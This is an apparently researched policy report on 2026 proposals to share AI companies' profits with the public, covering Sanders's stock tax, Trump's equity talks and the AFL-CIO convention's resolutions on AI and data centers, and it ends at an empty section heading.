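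Critics asked what would happen if AI stocks crashed. Sanders told AP, "We're not going to lose any money," and the news release says the companies would bear the losses. The government would not have paid for the shares, so it could not lose an investment, but the fund would lose value, as other shareholders' holdings would. If share prices halved, the yearly payment would fall to about $515, which could hurt people who had come to rely on it.

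Axios also asked whether the tax would take money from the ordinary people it is meant to help, because retirement accounts and public pension funds own the same stocks. On paper, most people would come out ahead. Each person's share of the fund would be about $20,600, so only someone with more than $41,000 of the taxed shares would lose more than they gained by giving up half. Stock ownership is very unequal, and most Americans own less than that. But the pension funds would take their loss immediately, while the gains would depend on yearly votes in Congress.

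### Trump's voluntary partnership

On June 5 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public," which would become a partner of the AI companies. He said, "I have spoken to all of them," according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. The day before, the news site NOTUS had reported preliminary talks between senior officials and AI executives, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They discussed having the companies hand over shares voluntarily and using the returns for public purposes, such as dividends for all households. Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, well before OpenAI's paper on the wealth fund.

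*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites four people who said that certain AI companies had not taken part in the conversations Trump described. The White House meeting Trump announced for that week was not on anyone's schedule, and a person familiar with Anthropic's contacts with the government said they had included no talks about equity. Several sources suspected that the idea came from Altman and that OpenAI wanted protection against failure. One said it was "hard to fail when the government is attached to you." These sources were anonymous, and some work in OpenAI's industry, so their comments are better evidence of rivals' suspicions than of Altman's motives. A former Trump aide told the newspaper that Trump's remarks were an "opening move" to start negotiations.

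Under this plan, existing shareholders would give up part of their ownership, but only in companies that agreed. Nolan reported that industry sources guessed at stakes of 1% to 5%. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that nobody had decided who would run the fund, whether its shares would carry votes or how the money would reach households. The administration would probably need authority from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to place them in a government-affiliated body.

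The amounts are also very different from Sanders's. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* gave the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. If the government sold the stake and divided the proceeds, each American would get less than $180. If it kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value a year, each person would get about $9 a year. Larger stakes in several companies would bring more, but not enough to replace anyone's wages.

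Trump said he and Sanders "have certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. Some of Trump's allies were even closer to Sanders. Nolan reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted the government to force AI companies to give up 50% of their equity. Sanders met Altman in early June, and people in the room told AP that the two remained far apart on the size of the stake. Sanders told AP that Altman and Trump might be trying to "buy off the public."

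The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz saw a risk of corruption in the voluntary plan. They argued that a company giving shares to the administration would expect something in return, such as weaker regulation, and that the public might never learn what. They also expected the shares to come without voting rights. In August, after reports that OpenAI was considering a 5% stake for the government, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) again argued for a tax. A tax has the advantage that the same rule applies to every company and Congress debates it in public. The professors helped design the rival Sanders bill, so they were not neutral, but that doesn't invalidate their point about private bargains.

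### Shares in exchange for federal money

In another model, the government buys its stake, as it did when it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for billions of dollars in federal funding. Reuters listed this as one way for Trump to get shares in AI companies, which constantly need cash.

When the government buys new shares in a company, taxpayers pay for the stake rather than the existing owners. If the government puts $10,000 into a company worth $90,000, it gets 10% of a company now worth $100,000. The old owners have a smaller percentage, but their shares are still worth $90,000. The public gains only if the investment earns more than the government pays to borrow the money, and it loses if the company fails. A government agency would hold the shares, and the deal would determine whether they came with votes. The returns would go to the government, and households would get a payment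 only if Congress created one.

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), has an objection that applies most strongly to this version. He believes AI stocks are a bubble and that a wealth fund could put tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars of public money into them. This would raise prices and help the present owners sell at a profit. A stock tax would put no public money into the companies, but Baker also objects to every plan on the grounds that politicians who call for a fund lend support to the companies' claim that AI will transform the economy, which helps keep share prices high.

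### Anthropic's digital dividend

The government can also share the income from AI without owning or voting stock in AI companies. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework that mentions "digital dividends" funded by taxes on the digital sector. Companies would pay the tax in cash, and the government would pass the money on to the public.

Anthropic did not endorse the idea. Its framework has three levels of response, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. The digital dividend appears only at the highest level, on a list of candidate policies the company was "not yet ready to advocate." The list also includes AI sovereign wealth funds and partial ownership for workers. At the lowest level, Anthropic does recommend a form of equity, through the investment accounts that the federal government already sets up for children at birth. These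 accounts can hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company wants to extend them to adults and allow AI shares in them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at about the same time that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), Fortune reported. The government could tax revenue or the amount of computing, and so collect money even from a company that made no profit. But a tax on revenue alone would raise little from AI developers at their present size. A 5% tax on Anthropic's $47 billion in revenue would bring in about $2.4 billion, or $7 per American. To pay everyone $1,000, Congress would have to tax the technology industry much more broadly, or wait for AI revenue to grow many times over.

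For someone who mainly fears government control of AI, the lack of votes is an advantage of a cash tax.

### The government as an owner

David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI czar but was still an adviser, feared that control. He wrote on June 5 that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a government that owned AI could use it to watch citizens, enforce political conformity and deny benefits to people who didn't comply. He partly blamed AI executives, whose predictions of mass job losses had frightened the public, and joked about almost supporting the Sanders bill as "a stupidity tax," Ma reported.

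A 2% stake without votes would hardly give the government such power, but half the votes and a block of directors at every large AI company might. Polcz replied in the Stanford Law School interview that the alternative also concentrates power, because a few executives now decide how to introduce the technology and who benefits. The government can put heavy pressure on AI companies without owning them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz pointed out that directives from the executive branch had recently forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline.

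Sanders's bill relies on the commission, which the professors compare to the Federal Reserve, to prevent political control. That protection depends heavily on the rule that the president may not fire commissioners at will. Baker doubted that such a rule would survive, because the Supreme Court had just sided with the president on the power to dismiss supposedly independent officials. If Baker is right, the president would in practice control any votes the public acquired. Bearer-Friend said in the interview that, of all the objections to the tax, the one about political insulation rang "most true," and that the law would need firewalls against direct control by the executive. The bill contains such firewalls, but the courts may not uphold them.

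Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, told Reuters that a government with a stake would focus on making its investment pay off instead of protecting the public interest. This conflict grows with the size of the stake. If a new safety rule reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, a government with a 2% stake would lose $2 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. Voters would also lose money under the Sanders bill, because a 10% drop across all the companies would cut each person's yearly payment by about $100.

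Bearer-Friend answered by citing CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, which has more than $300 billion invested. California has continued to regulate industry even though stricter rules can reduce the fund's profits. The example is more reassuring about small stakes than large ones. CalPERS spreads its money over thousands of investments, so no single regulation affects its returns much, whereas the AI fund would own half of a few dozen companies in related businesses. A government that taxed AI revenue would also have some interest in the industry's growth, but it would not sit on the boards of the companies it regulates.

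### Tax or taking

The compulsory plan also faces a constitutional objection. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), an article on the libertarian-leaning law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argued that a 50% claim on a company's stock is such a taking. If the courts agreed, the government would owe the owners the shares' market value, about $7 trillion, which would defeat the plan's purpose.

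Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Congress has broad power to tax and that a tax need not be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. The professors also argue that issuing new shares reduces the value of the old ones but does not confiscate them.

Their own article shows that the outcome is uncertain. Courts are more likely to find a taking when the government singles out one owner, demands a particular piece of property or reserves the proceeds for a specific purpose. The Sanders bill covers a whole class of companies, which favors calling it a tax. But it requires a particular kind of property, the company's own stock, and puts it in a special fund. Courts are also more likely to see a tax when the property is interchangeable, like money. Nobody has tested this for publicly traded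 shares, the professors write. The argument for a tax is presumably weaker for a private company, whose shares have no market price.

The second constitutional problem is that Congress must divide a "direct" federal tax among the states in proportion to their populations, which would be nearly impossible for a tax on companies concentrated in California and Washington. The bill calls its tax an excise, a type exempt from that rule, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that its economic effect looks more like that of a property tax. The oyster case doesn't help here because it concerned a state tax.

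The stock tax avoids the usual difficulty of valuing a private company. As the online magazine Reboot explains, a company can issue shares for a half stake without knowing what they are worth. But the fund would need a valuation to pay out 5% of its value. For private companies, the Treasury would have to rely on the most recent share sale or an appraisal. If that price was too high, the fund would owe more than it could afford. Nolan noted that a voluntary donation has a similar problem, since OpenAI's shares would have no agreed market price until the company went public.

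### Effects on investment

Critics quoted by The Center Square, a news service, said the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad. The bill includes rules that partly address this. A company that moved its legal home overseas would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did substantial business there, with an exception for companies that have real operations in the new country. A company that paid too little tax would owe a 60% stake instead of 50%, which means issuing three new shares for every two existing ones. But these rules apply mainly to existing companies and would not stop an entrepreneur from starting a new one in another country.

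The professors concede that a stock tax would slow AI development, because investors would own less of what they paid for and public directors might delay some products. They consider this a smaller harm than the ones AI is already causing. But they assumed that the public's stake would be too small to give it control, and investors would lose much more if the stake were 50%. Sanders might not see a delay as a drawback, since part of his purpose is to be able to slow AI down.

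Fortune's open questions included who would choose the fund's investments and how the fund would earn income from them. The magazine added that public ownership would not by itself make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. A worker who lost a job to AI would receive the same $1,000 from Sanders's fund as everyone else, unless Congress decided otherwise.

*Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass the bill while Republicans controlled it. Trump's version had better political prospects because it required no tax and the companies could decline. But because it was voluntary, its size would depend on how much the companies were willing to give.

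## What the June 2026 convention decided on AI and data centers

Hundreds of delegates from the AFL-CIO's 65 affiliates met in Minneapolis from June 7 to 10, 2026. They reelected Liz Shuler unopposed and celebrated the return of the service employees' union, SEIU. The officers' new terms last five years, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO’s 30th Constitutional Convention kicked off in Minneapolis*, so the resolutions the delegates adopted will probably guide the federation past the 2028 presidential race.

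The federation invited none of the politicians who might run in that race because it did not want the event to be too political, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. Union leaders criticized them anyway. Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, called Gavin Newsom's recent executive order on AI "not helpful," saying it produced more research when workers needed action. On the Tuesday of the convention, speakers stood under a banner that read "AI should work for us" and attacked digital replicas, "bossware" that monitors employees, and surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set each customer's price.

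AI came up in at least six resolutions, judging by the North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. In health care, the federation wants AI to support professional judgment, not replace it. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, it wants people to oversee any automation and the agency to be open about the technology that processes claims. The delegates were most specific about grocery stores, where they supported bans on electronic shelf labels (digital price tags that a store can change remotely) and endorsed a bill in Congress against price gouging.

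### Resolution 7 on AI

The delegates made their main decisions on AI in Resolution 7, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, which the Executive Council had submitted. The resolution also covers trade, shipbuilding, energy and extreme weather. Axios reported that it passed easily, and the school administrators' union, AFSA, said the convention adopted its resolutions unanimously. Resolution 7 repeats the eight principles of October 2025 and adds a campaign with three objectives: guardrails, guarantees and growth.

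The federation wants its guardrails written into law, through "worker-centered legislation in every state" that protects people from discrimination, invasions of privacy, and harm to their health, on the job and elsewhere. It also wants governments not to let AI make decisions that determine people's rights or use it as an excuse to eliminate jobs. Under such a rule, a city probably could not let software decide who qualifies for housing aid, even if the software was usually right. Shuler told Mueller that the states were "where the game is" because little was happening in Washington with "the tech bros in charge of the White House."

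The guarantees are for workers whose jobs AI changes or eliminates. The federation wants to prevent job losses where it can, through bargaining, legislation and executive action, and to create a stronger safety net for those who lose their jobs anyway. Government, employers and Big Tech "must share in the responsibility" for that safety net. This suggests that the companies should help pay for it. But the delegates specified no tax, contribution or amount, so a technology company could claim to be doing its share by offering free online courses.

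The delegates were more specific about trade. In the same resolution, they called for all tariff revenue to go to programs that directly benefit working people, including unemployment insurance, health care and Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The federation says sabotage of that program has deprived nearly 200,000 workers of help. Resolution 7 doesn't propose a similar program for people displaced by AI, though that would be an obvious next step. In a separate resolution, the convention endorsed higher taxes on corporations and wealthy people, and Congress could use that revenue to pay for a safety net.

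Under "growth," the federation repeats its demand that employers bargain over how they develop and deploy AI. The demand explicitly includes public employers, but many public workers can't bargain over anything. People's World noted that the Trump administration has taken bargaining rights away from 1.3 million federal workers. *Major resolutions passed by AFL-CIO reflect strong, growing labor movement* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the convention also condemned Virginia's Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, for vetoing a bill on collective bargaining for public workers.

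The growth objective also comes closest in Resolution 7 to saying who should receive the income from AI. In it, the delegates demanded policies that let workers "share in the economic gains" of technology, but they didn't mention shares in companies, a public fund or a dividend. The phrase could cover higher wages, a shorter week, a tax on profits or the wealth fund that Bernie Sanders proposed in a Senate bill eight days after the convention, although that fund would pay everyone, not only workers. The convention did touch on ownership in its resolution on organizing, which includes using pension capital for worker-friendly investments. Pension funds own shares on behalf of their members, so the unions already had a model of collective ownership, but Resolution 7 doesn't apply it to AI companies.

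The part on AI ends by warning elected leaders that they can "stand with Big Tech's drive to maximize profits at all cost" or with working people, "But you can't do both." This is hard to apply as a test for candidates because the delegates didn't tie it to any bill or vote. They were stricter about unions' own rights, and Resolution 5 makes support for collective bargaining a condition of labor's endorsement. A candidate who supported bargaining but opposed human review of firings could apparently still qualify.

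### The data center compromise

Resolution 7 covers data centers separately from AI, under its plans for electricity, and in a much friendlier tone. The federation calls them "the physical foundation for the internet and the digital economy" and wants to keep them in the United States for privacy and national security. Neither part mentions the other's subject. The separation probably made agreement easier, since an electrician who builds data centers and a nurse who distrusts hospital software could both vote for the whole text. But AI runs in data centers, so a decision about one affects the other.

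The federation's main condition is that union members make the equipment, build the data centers, and then run, guard and maintain them. The same condition applies to the power plants and lines that supply the centers. Present practice is far from this. Even in construction, only about a third of data center work is union, according to a contractors' survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), though that is about three times the rate for construction as a whole.

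Data centers would also have to pay a "fair share" of energy and water costs. If a utility spends $100 million on power lines and substations for a new data center and spreads the cost evenly over a million customers, each pays $100. If the state makes the data center pay instead, the other customers pay nothing extra unless the company closes the site before covering the cost. The delegates didn't specify which costs count. A data center's demand can also drive up the price of electricity itself, but it is much harder to work out how much of that increase the data center caused.

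The federation wants to protect jobs in energy-intensive factories, which compete with data centers for power. It also wants more electricity from all sources and faster permits, and it opposes "false solutions" that would hold back investment in the power sector. So its answer to rising bills is mainly to build more supply and charge data centers for it. It puts much less emphasis on limiting demand, although it does want laws that make data centers conserve energy and water.

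The delegates explicitly left each state to decide what a fair share of taxes is. A state would look first at whether any tax exemption or other subsidy comes with labor standards, transparency and a clawback, which lets the government recover the money if the company breaks its promises. For example, if a state waived $20 million in sales tax on a company's servers in return for union construction and 100 permanent jobs, and the company hired only 50 people, the state could demand some or all of the $20 million. The federation therefore doesn't oppose data center subsidies that have enforceable conditions.

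Shuler told Mueller that the debate on the convention floor had led to a "unified approach" that would not pit workers against communities. The sheet metal and transportation workers' union, SMART (2026), similarly described the outcome as a commitment to union jobs on data centers without sacrificing communities or giving handouts to corporate elites.

Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, said the resolution fell short, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). She wanted "to get all of the unions in one room" to compare how AI affects each industry, and then plan human-centered technology from the start instead of attaching labor provisions to whatever the companies build.

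### Who gains and who pays

Unlike teachers and nurses, construction workers depend on their union for their next job. When a project ends, the union sends them to another, and if nobody is building, they live on unemployment benefits until those run out, Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law. In April 2026, companies were spending about $50 billion a year to build data centers, more than governments were spending on transportation infrastructure.

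This was only 2.3% of all construction spending in the country, but for some unions it is most of the work. In Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), an apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, said that data centers made up 60% of the work at an International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) local. The work can be grueling. Andres Gutierrez, a union steward at an Amazon data center on the edge of Silicon Valley, was working 58 hours a week and couldn't wait to leave. The site was so crowded that people kept yelling at each other to move ladders.

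Construction unions provide technology companies with skilled workers, and they also speak for projects at city council meetings and lobby local lawmakers to approve them, which helps in towns where the projects are unpopular. Rob Bair, who heads the building trades council in Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that data centers "create a hell of a lot of construction jobs" and that communities should ask the companies for what they need instead of just refusing. In April, North America's Building Trades Unions, an umbrella group for these unions, signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for their Stargate campus in Michigan. Jacobin reported that about 700 union members were working there by the summer and that thousands more were due to join them.

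The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in July. A Heatmap Pro poll in August found 75% opposed, though the wording of the questions may have differed. People worry about higher electric bills, water shortages, noise and pollution, and most of them will never work on a construction site.

The nurses object mainly to the software. In a fact sheet, National Nurses United (2026) argued that hospitals use AI tools to reduce staffing and control how nurses work. According to the union, at least 15 hospital systems use software from the data company Palantir, and hospital executives say it manages 21% of all hospital beds in the country. At Sanders's press conference in April, the union's co-president Jamie Brown called the growth of data centers "a public health crisis, an environmental crisis, and a workers' rights crisis."

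Unions also disagree about whether data centers help or hurt public budgets. The IBEW warned members that bans would cost communities tax revenue, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), whose members' pay comes largely from that revenue, objects to the tax breaks data centers receive. *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution from AFSCME's August convention, describes the breaks as unnecessary and a net loss, because data centers don't bring in enough other revenue to make up for them. Both unions can be right in different places. A data center that pays full property tax and needs few public services helps a town's budget, whereas one with a long exemption may never bring in as much as it costs the town. The effect depends heavily on the terms of each deal, which companies often keep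 secret, so AFSCME also wants to prohibit nondisclosure agreements as far as the law allows.

### The case for a moratorium

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted to stop construction until Congress had dealt with these problems. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban the construction of new data centers until a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI was in force. The safeguards would have to cover workers, consumers and the environment, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026), a report on the bill's announcement in March. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, two weeks after the convention (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Her office said the bill would also stop the expansion of existing data centers.

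Their main argument is that the pause would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up," as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office put it in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez added that Congress had a moral duty to stop the expansion until it could address the "existential harm" AI poses to society.

A moratorium would also give Congress leverage. Delegates in Minneapolis complained that Big Tech was spending a fortune to prevent any guardrails. AI companies need more and more computing power, so a halt would cost them more every month and give them a reason to accept a law they now oppose. Similarly, in bargaining over workplace AI, an employer has more reason to compromise before the software is running than afterwards.

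A pause on data center construction would be difficult for a federation of unions because much of the harm would fall on construction workers, who would lose work immediately. A nurse would gain nothing until Congress passed the safeguards, because existing data centers would keep running the hospital's software. If Congress failed to agree on a law, the pause would have no end date. A Congress willing to halt a major industry could probably pass the safeguards directly.

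When Mueller suggested that Shuler would not support a moratorium, Shuler agreed, saying only "No." Shuler had just mentioned the threat that companies would move data centers abroad, where American unions would have little say in who built them. Lynch didn't support a moratorium either, and told Axios that hospitals and universities would need the data centers too.

The convention took place as a campaign for a moratorium on AI data centers was growing. The day after it closed, Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced a letter to Congress that cited electricity prices, water, pollution and lost jobs. Later that month Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, endorsed a national moratorium. The moratorium bill was still unlikely to pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez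 Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and had only nine cosponsors in the House. In UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026), the plumbers' and pipefitters' union complained that Pallone had "blindsided allies and opponents alike" and urged its members to get involved at every level of government.

Few unions endorsed the bill. About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions had appeared with Sanders in April, but Bloomberg Law found that only two, from the nurses and the flight attendants, explicitly supported a slowdown. Of those two unions, only the nurses formally endorsed the bill. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, who was also there, said that her union wanted safeguards rather than a moratorium and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO." The American Association of University Professors, which is affiliated with Weingarten's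 union, had already endorsed the bill. It also criticized universities for signing multimillion-dollar AI contracts without knowing what they would use the technology for.

### From the convention to the states

Shuler's refusal was firmer than the text the delegates had approved. The data center provisions in Resolution 7 favor growth on certain conditions but don't mention a moratorium. Parts of the labor movement could therefore support a moratorium without contradicting those provisions, and some did within weeks.

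In July the Huron Valley Area Labor Federation, the AFL-CIO's regional body in southeastern Michigan, called for a moratorium on new large data centers. Its area includes the township where union members are building the Stargate campus. The federation's president, Ian Robinson, acknowledged that data centers create union jobs, but said most of its 22,000 workers were in other industries and got nothing from the construction, while "they sure as hell pay the cost," according to WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026). Later that month National Nurses United called for state and local moratoriums in North Carolina.

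AFSCME went further than any other affiliate outside the nurses' union. At its August convention in Chicago, delegates approved a resolution that opposes all state and local subsidies for data centers, while the AFL-CIO accepts them with conditions. The resolution calls for local hiring, prevailing wages and apprenticeships, but doesn't insist on union labor. It also states that AFSCME and its affiliates "should consider supporting" state and local moratoriums "as appropriate," to give governments time to study the effects. This allows local unions to support a pause but doesn't commit them to it. AFSCME also promised to press for its standards within the AFL-CIO.

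State governments were also acting on their own. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had long recruited data centers, then paused new connections to the electric grid until the state completed an audit. In August, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had celebrated a $20 billion investment by Amazon the year before, signed an order that tightened the rules for developers.

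The building trades responded with a coalition, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which began work on September 28 and drew wide attention in October. It describes itself as the first national partnership of its kind between labor and business (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), its backers include OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data center company owned by Blackstone. Five unions joined them: the electrical workers, the plumbers and pipefitters, SMART, the ironworkers and the insulators. The alliance wants to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027, and hopes that in return they won't impose moratoriums. It planned its first campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

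In the alliance's Ohio poll, 67% of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Opinion reversed when the pollsters added that the data centers would pledge to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. This is encouraging for the unions, because the AFL-CIO wants to make similar promises binding. But respondents were reacting to a pledge, which people whose bills have already gone up may not believe. The poll's sponsors also had an interest in the result.

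The alliance's public goals are compatible with Resolution 7, which provides for partnerships with businesses that "choose a different path." Its membership is harder to reconcile with the warning that politicians can't stand with both Big Tech and working people, because it joins five building trades unions with OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies. A governor who sided with OpenAI on this issue could fairly point out that these unions did so first. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* said the alliance exposed some of the labor movement's tension over AI.

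By the end of October the AFL-CIO was pressing state legislatures to restrict AI at work while some of its affiliates campaigned for data centers. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, quoted Arthur Wheaton of Cornell University, who called it a misconception that unions all have to agree: "One loses, the other might gain." Many disputes within the federation are like this. Vachon told Bloomberg Law that the AFL-CIO had eventually worked through its disputes over climate policy, but thought the AI dispute was more direct because the technology itself was the threat.

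In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), Stephen Lerner, a veteran organizer who worked on the Justice for Janitors campaign, argued that the data center boom could hurt the building trades too. He wrote that 80% of construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, most under contracts that covered many employers, compared with 11% now. Unions now rely on project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for a single large project. When members move to these well-paid jobs, nonunion contractors take over the ordinary work they leave behind. Lerner believes this happened when Washington's Metro was built in the 1970s and 1980s, and expects it to happen again with data centers.

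The mechanism is plausible, but membership also declined for other reasons, and some evidence points the other way. Union locals told Jacobin they had doubled their apprentice classes to meet demand, and the building trades reached record membership in 2025. Lerner will have been right if the new apprentices leave when the data centers are finished, but if they stay after the boom, the union will have more people to compete for ordinary jobs.

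Resolution 7 settles what the AFL-CIO will ask of data centers that companies build, but not whether a state should pause construction, and it leaves tax decisions to the states. Shuler's "unified approach" describes the vote in Minneapolis better than what the unions have done since. The federation can discipline its state branches, but it can't tell the IBEW or AFSCME how to lobby. In Pennsylvania, the building trades want more data centers, while AFSCME members helped write the resolution that leaves room for moratoriums, and both can lobby the same governor. If two candidates there disagree about a pause, the split could also keep the state federation from reaching the two-thirds vote it needs to endorse either of them.

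A compromise is more likely over the terms of particular projects. In December, Labor Notes described construction unions as moving slowly toward one. Washington state has some examples of possible terms. WSLC (2026), a resolution drafted for the Washington State Labor Council, would require any data center that gets tax incentives or faster permits to report its progress on the resolution's goals. It would also have the council press for a surcharge to help insulate local homes. In Seattle, construction workers laid pipes that carry waste heat from a data center in a hotel to a 37-story office tower across the street.

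MLK Labor's *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* (2026) cites that project as a practical answer to residents' concerns. When Seattle's leaders announced support for a one-year moratorium in May, MLK Labor, the area's labor council, neither endorsed nor opposed it. The council asked the city to consult unions on both data center standards and the harm AI does to workers. Heat pipes and surcharges can help with data center standards, but a nurse whose hospital uses software to cut staff would still need the protection of a law or a contract.

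## Why Shuler doubted the equity plans, and what became of them

Liz Shuler gave her view of the equity plans in two short answers to Mueller, both about President Trump. Mueller said that Trump had "again today repeated this idea" of AI companies giving equity to the federal government so that the public could share the returns, and asked Shuler whether it was a good idea. In the question, Mueller did not mention Bernie Sanders's 50% stock tax, which was not yet a bill.

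### What Shuler told Semafor

Shuler replied that Trump had talked about such "schemes" in other industries, and that they "seem to never manifest, and certainly not to benefit working people." Shuler called the federation's own plan "more responsible" because Trump was "not interested in putting meaningful protections in place" to stop the companies from running away with the profits. Mueller then suggested that how companies created returns mattered more than the returns themselves. Shuler said "Yeah," and added that the federation hadn't taken a position when Trump tried equity plans in "a couple different industries," and that ceding equity was not "necessarily" its vision.

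Taken literally, the remark about having no position covers only Trump's stakes in companies such as the chipmaker Intel. It presumably applies to his AI idea too, since the convention had just adopted a long resolution on AI that did not mention equity.

Shuler therefore stopped short of rejecting public ownership of AI companies on the AFL-CIO's behalf. The federation had decided nothing, the word "necessarily" left room for a change of mind, and someone who distrusts a private bargain with Trump might still support a tax passed by Congress. Shuler could be blunt when she wanted to, and had just answered the question about a data center moratorium with "No." Semafor's article accurately calls her "skeptical," but it describes the proposal as one "floated on the left and right," which brings in Sanders's plan, and Mueller had not asked about that. Semafor edited the transcript for length,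 so some qualifications may be missing.

### Did Trump's earlier stakes materialize?

In the largest deal, Intel announced in August 2025 that the government had agreed to buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already promised to give away, so Congress did not have to approve new funds. Of the total, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips.

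Sanders had wanted something similar. He opposed the CHIPS Act in 2022 because it gave taxpayers no equity in return for the subsidies, Patterson and Mallaby say in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a July 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

Trump's method was more personal. Estrada (2026) wrote in *Trump's new corporate playbook* that the unpaid grants gave Trump leverage over Intel, and that it also mattered whether a chief executive could win him over. Trump said of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "I liked him, I thought he was good." According to Quartz (2026), Tan accepted the terms so quickly that Trump regretted not asking for more.

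The stake did very well as an investment. It was worth more than $50 billion in May 2026, Quartz reported, and about $42 billion in late July. The drop shows how uncertain such gains are, but even $42 billion is nearly five times what the government paid.

The Intel deal was also one of many. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, including a $400 million investment in the rare-earth miner MP Materials. Jefferies, an investment bank, put the total at about $27.6 billion in 37 deals in *When Washington Takes a Stake*.

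Shuler's claim that these deals "never manifest" is wrong as a general statement, but it fits some of them better than it fits Intel. Nine stakes in quantum computing companies that the Commerce Department announced in a single week were closer to outlines of an agreement than to signed contracts. Patterson recalled that Trump also talked about rescuing Spirit Airlines, but the rescue never came and the airline went bankrupt.

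### Did they benefit workers?

Shuler has a much better case here. Shortly before the Intel deal, Tan expected the company to end 2025 with about 75,000 workers, a quarter fewer than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Mallaby estimated that Intel had shed about 15% of its workforce since the government bought its stake. The stake didn't cause the cuts, since Tan had planned large ones before the deal, but it didn't prevent them.

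The terms gave the government little means to do so. Its ownership is passive, with no board seat or special right to information. It must vote with Intel's board on most shareholder matters. The government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business within five years. Intel put about a third of the government's shares in escrow, to be released as it meets milestones in a Pentagon chip program. None of these terms concerns jobs or pay.

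The public gave up some protection in the deal, which eliminated the clawback and profit-sharing provisions on $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. The AFL-CIO's convention told states to look for clawbacks when they judge subsidies for data centers. By that standard, the old grants were better for workers, although the shares have made far more money.

During the financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into rescuing General Motors, for a stake of roughly 60%. It lost about $10 billion when it sold the shares, Fortune reported, but GM survived, and so did many union jobs. With Intel, by contrast, the public is about $33 billion ahead on paper, but the workforce has shrunk. A government's profit or loss on a stake therefore doesn't show whether the investment helped the company's workers.

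### Where the gains go

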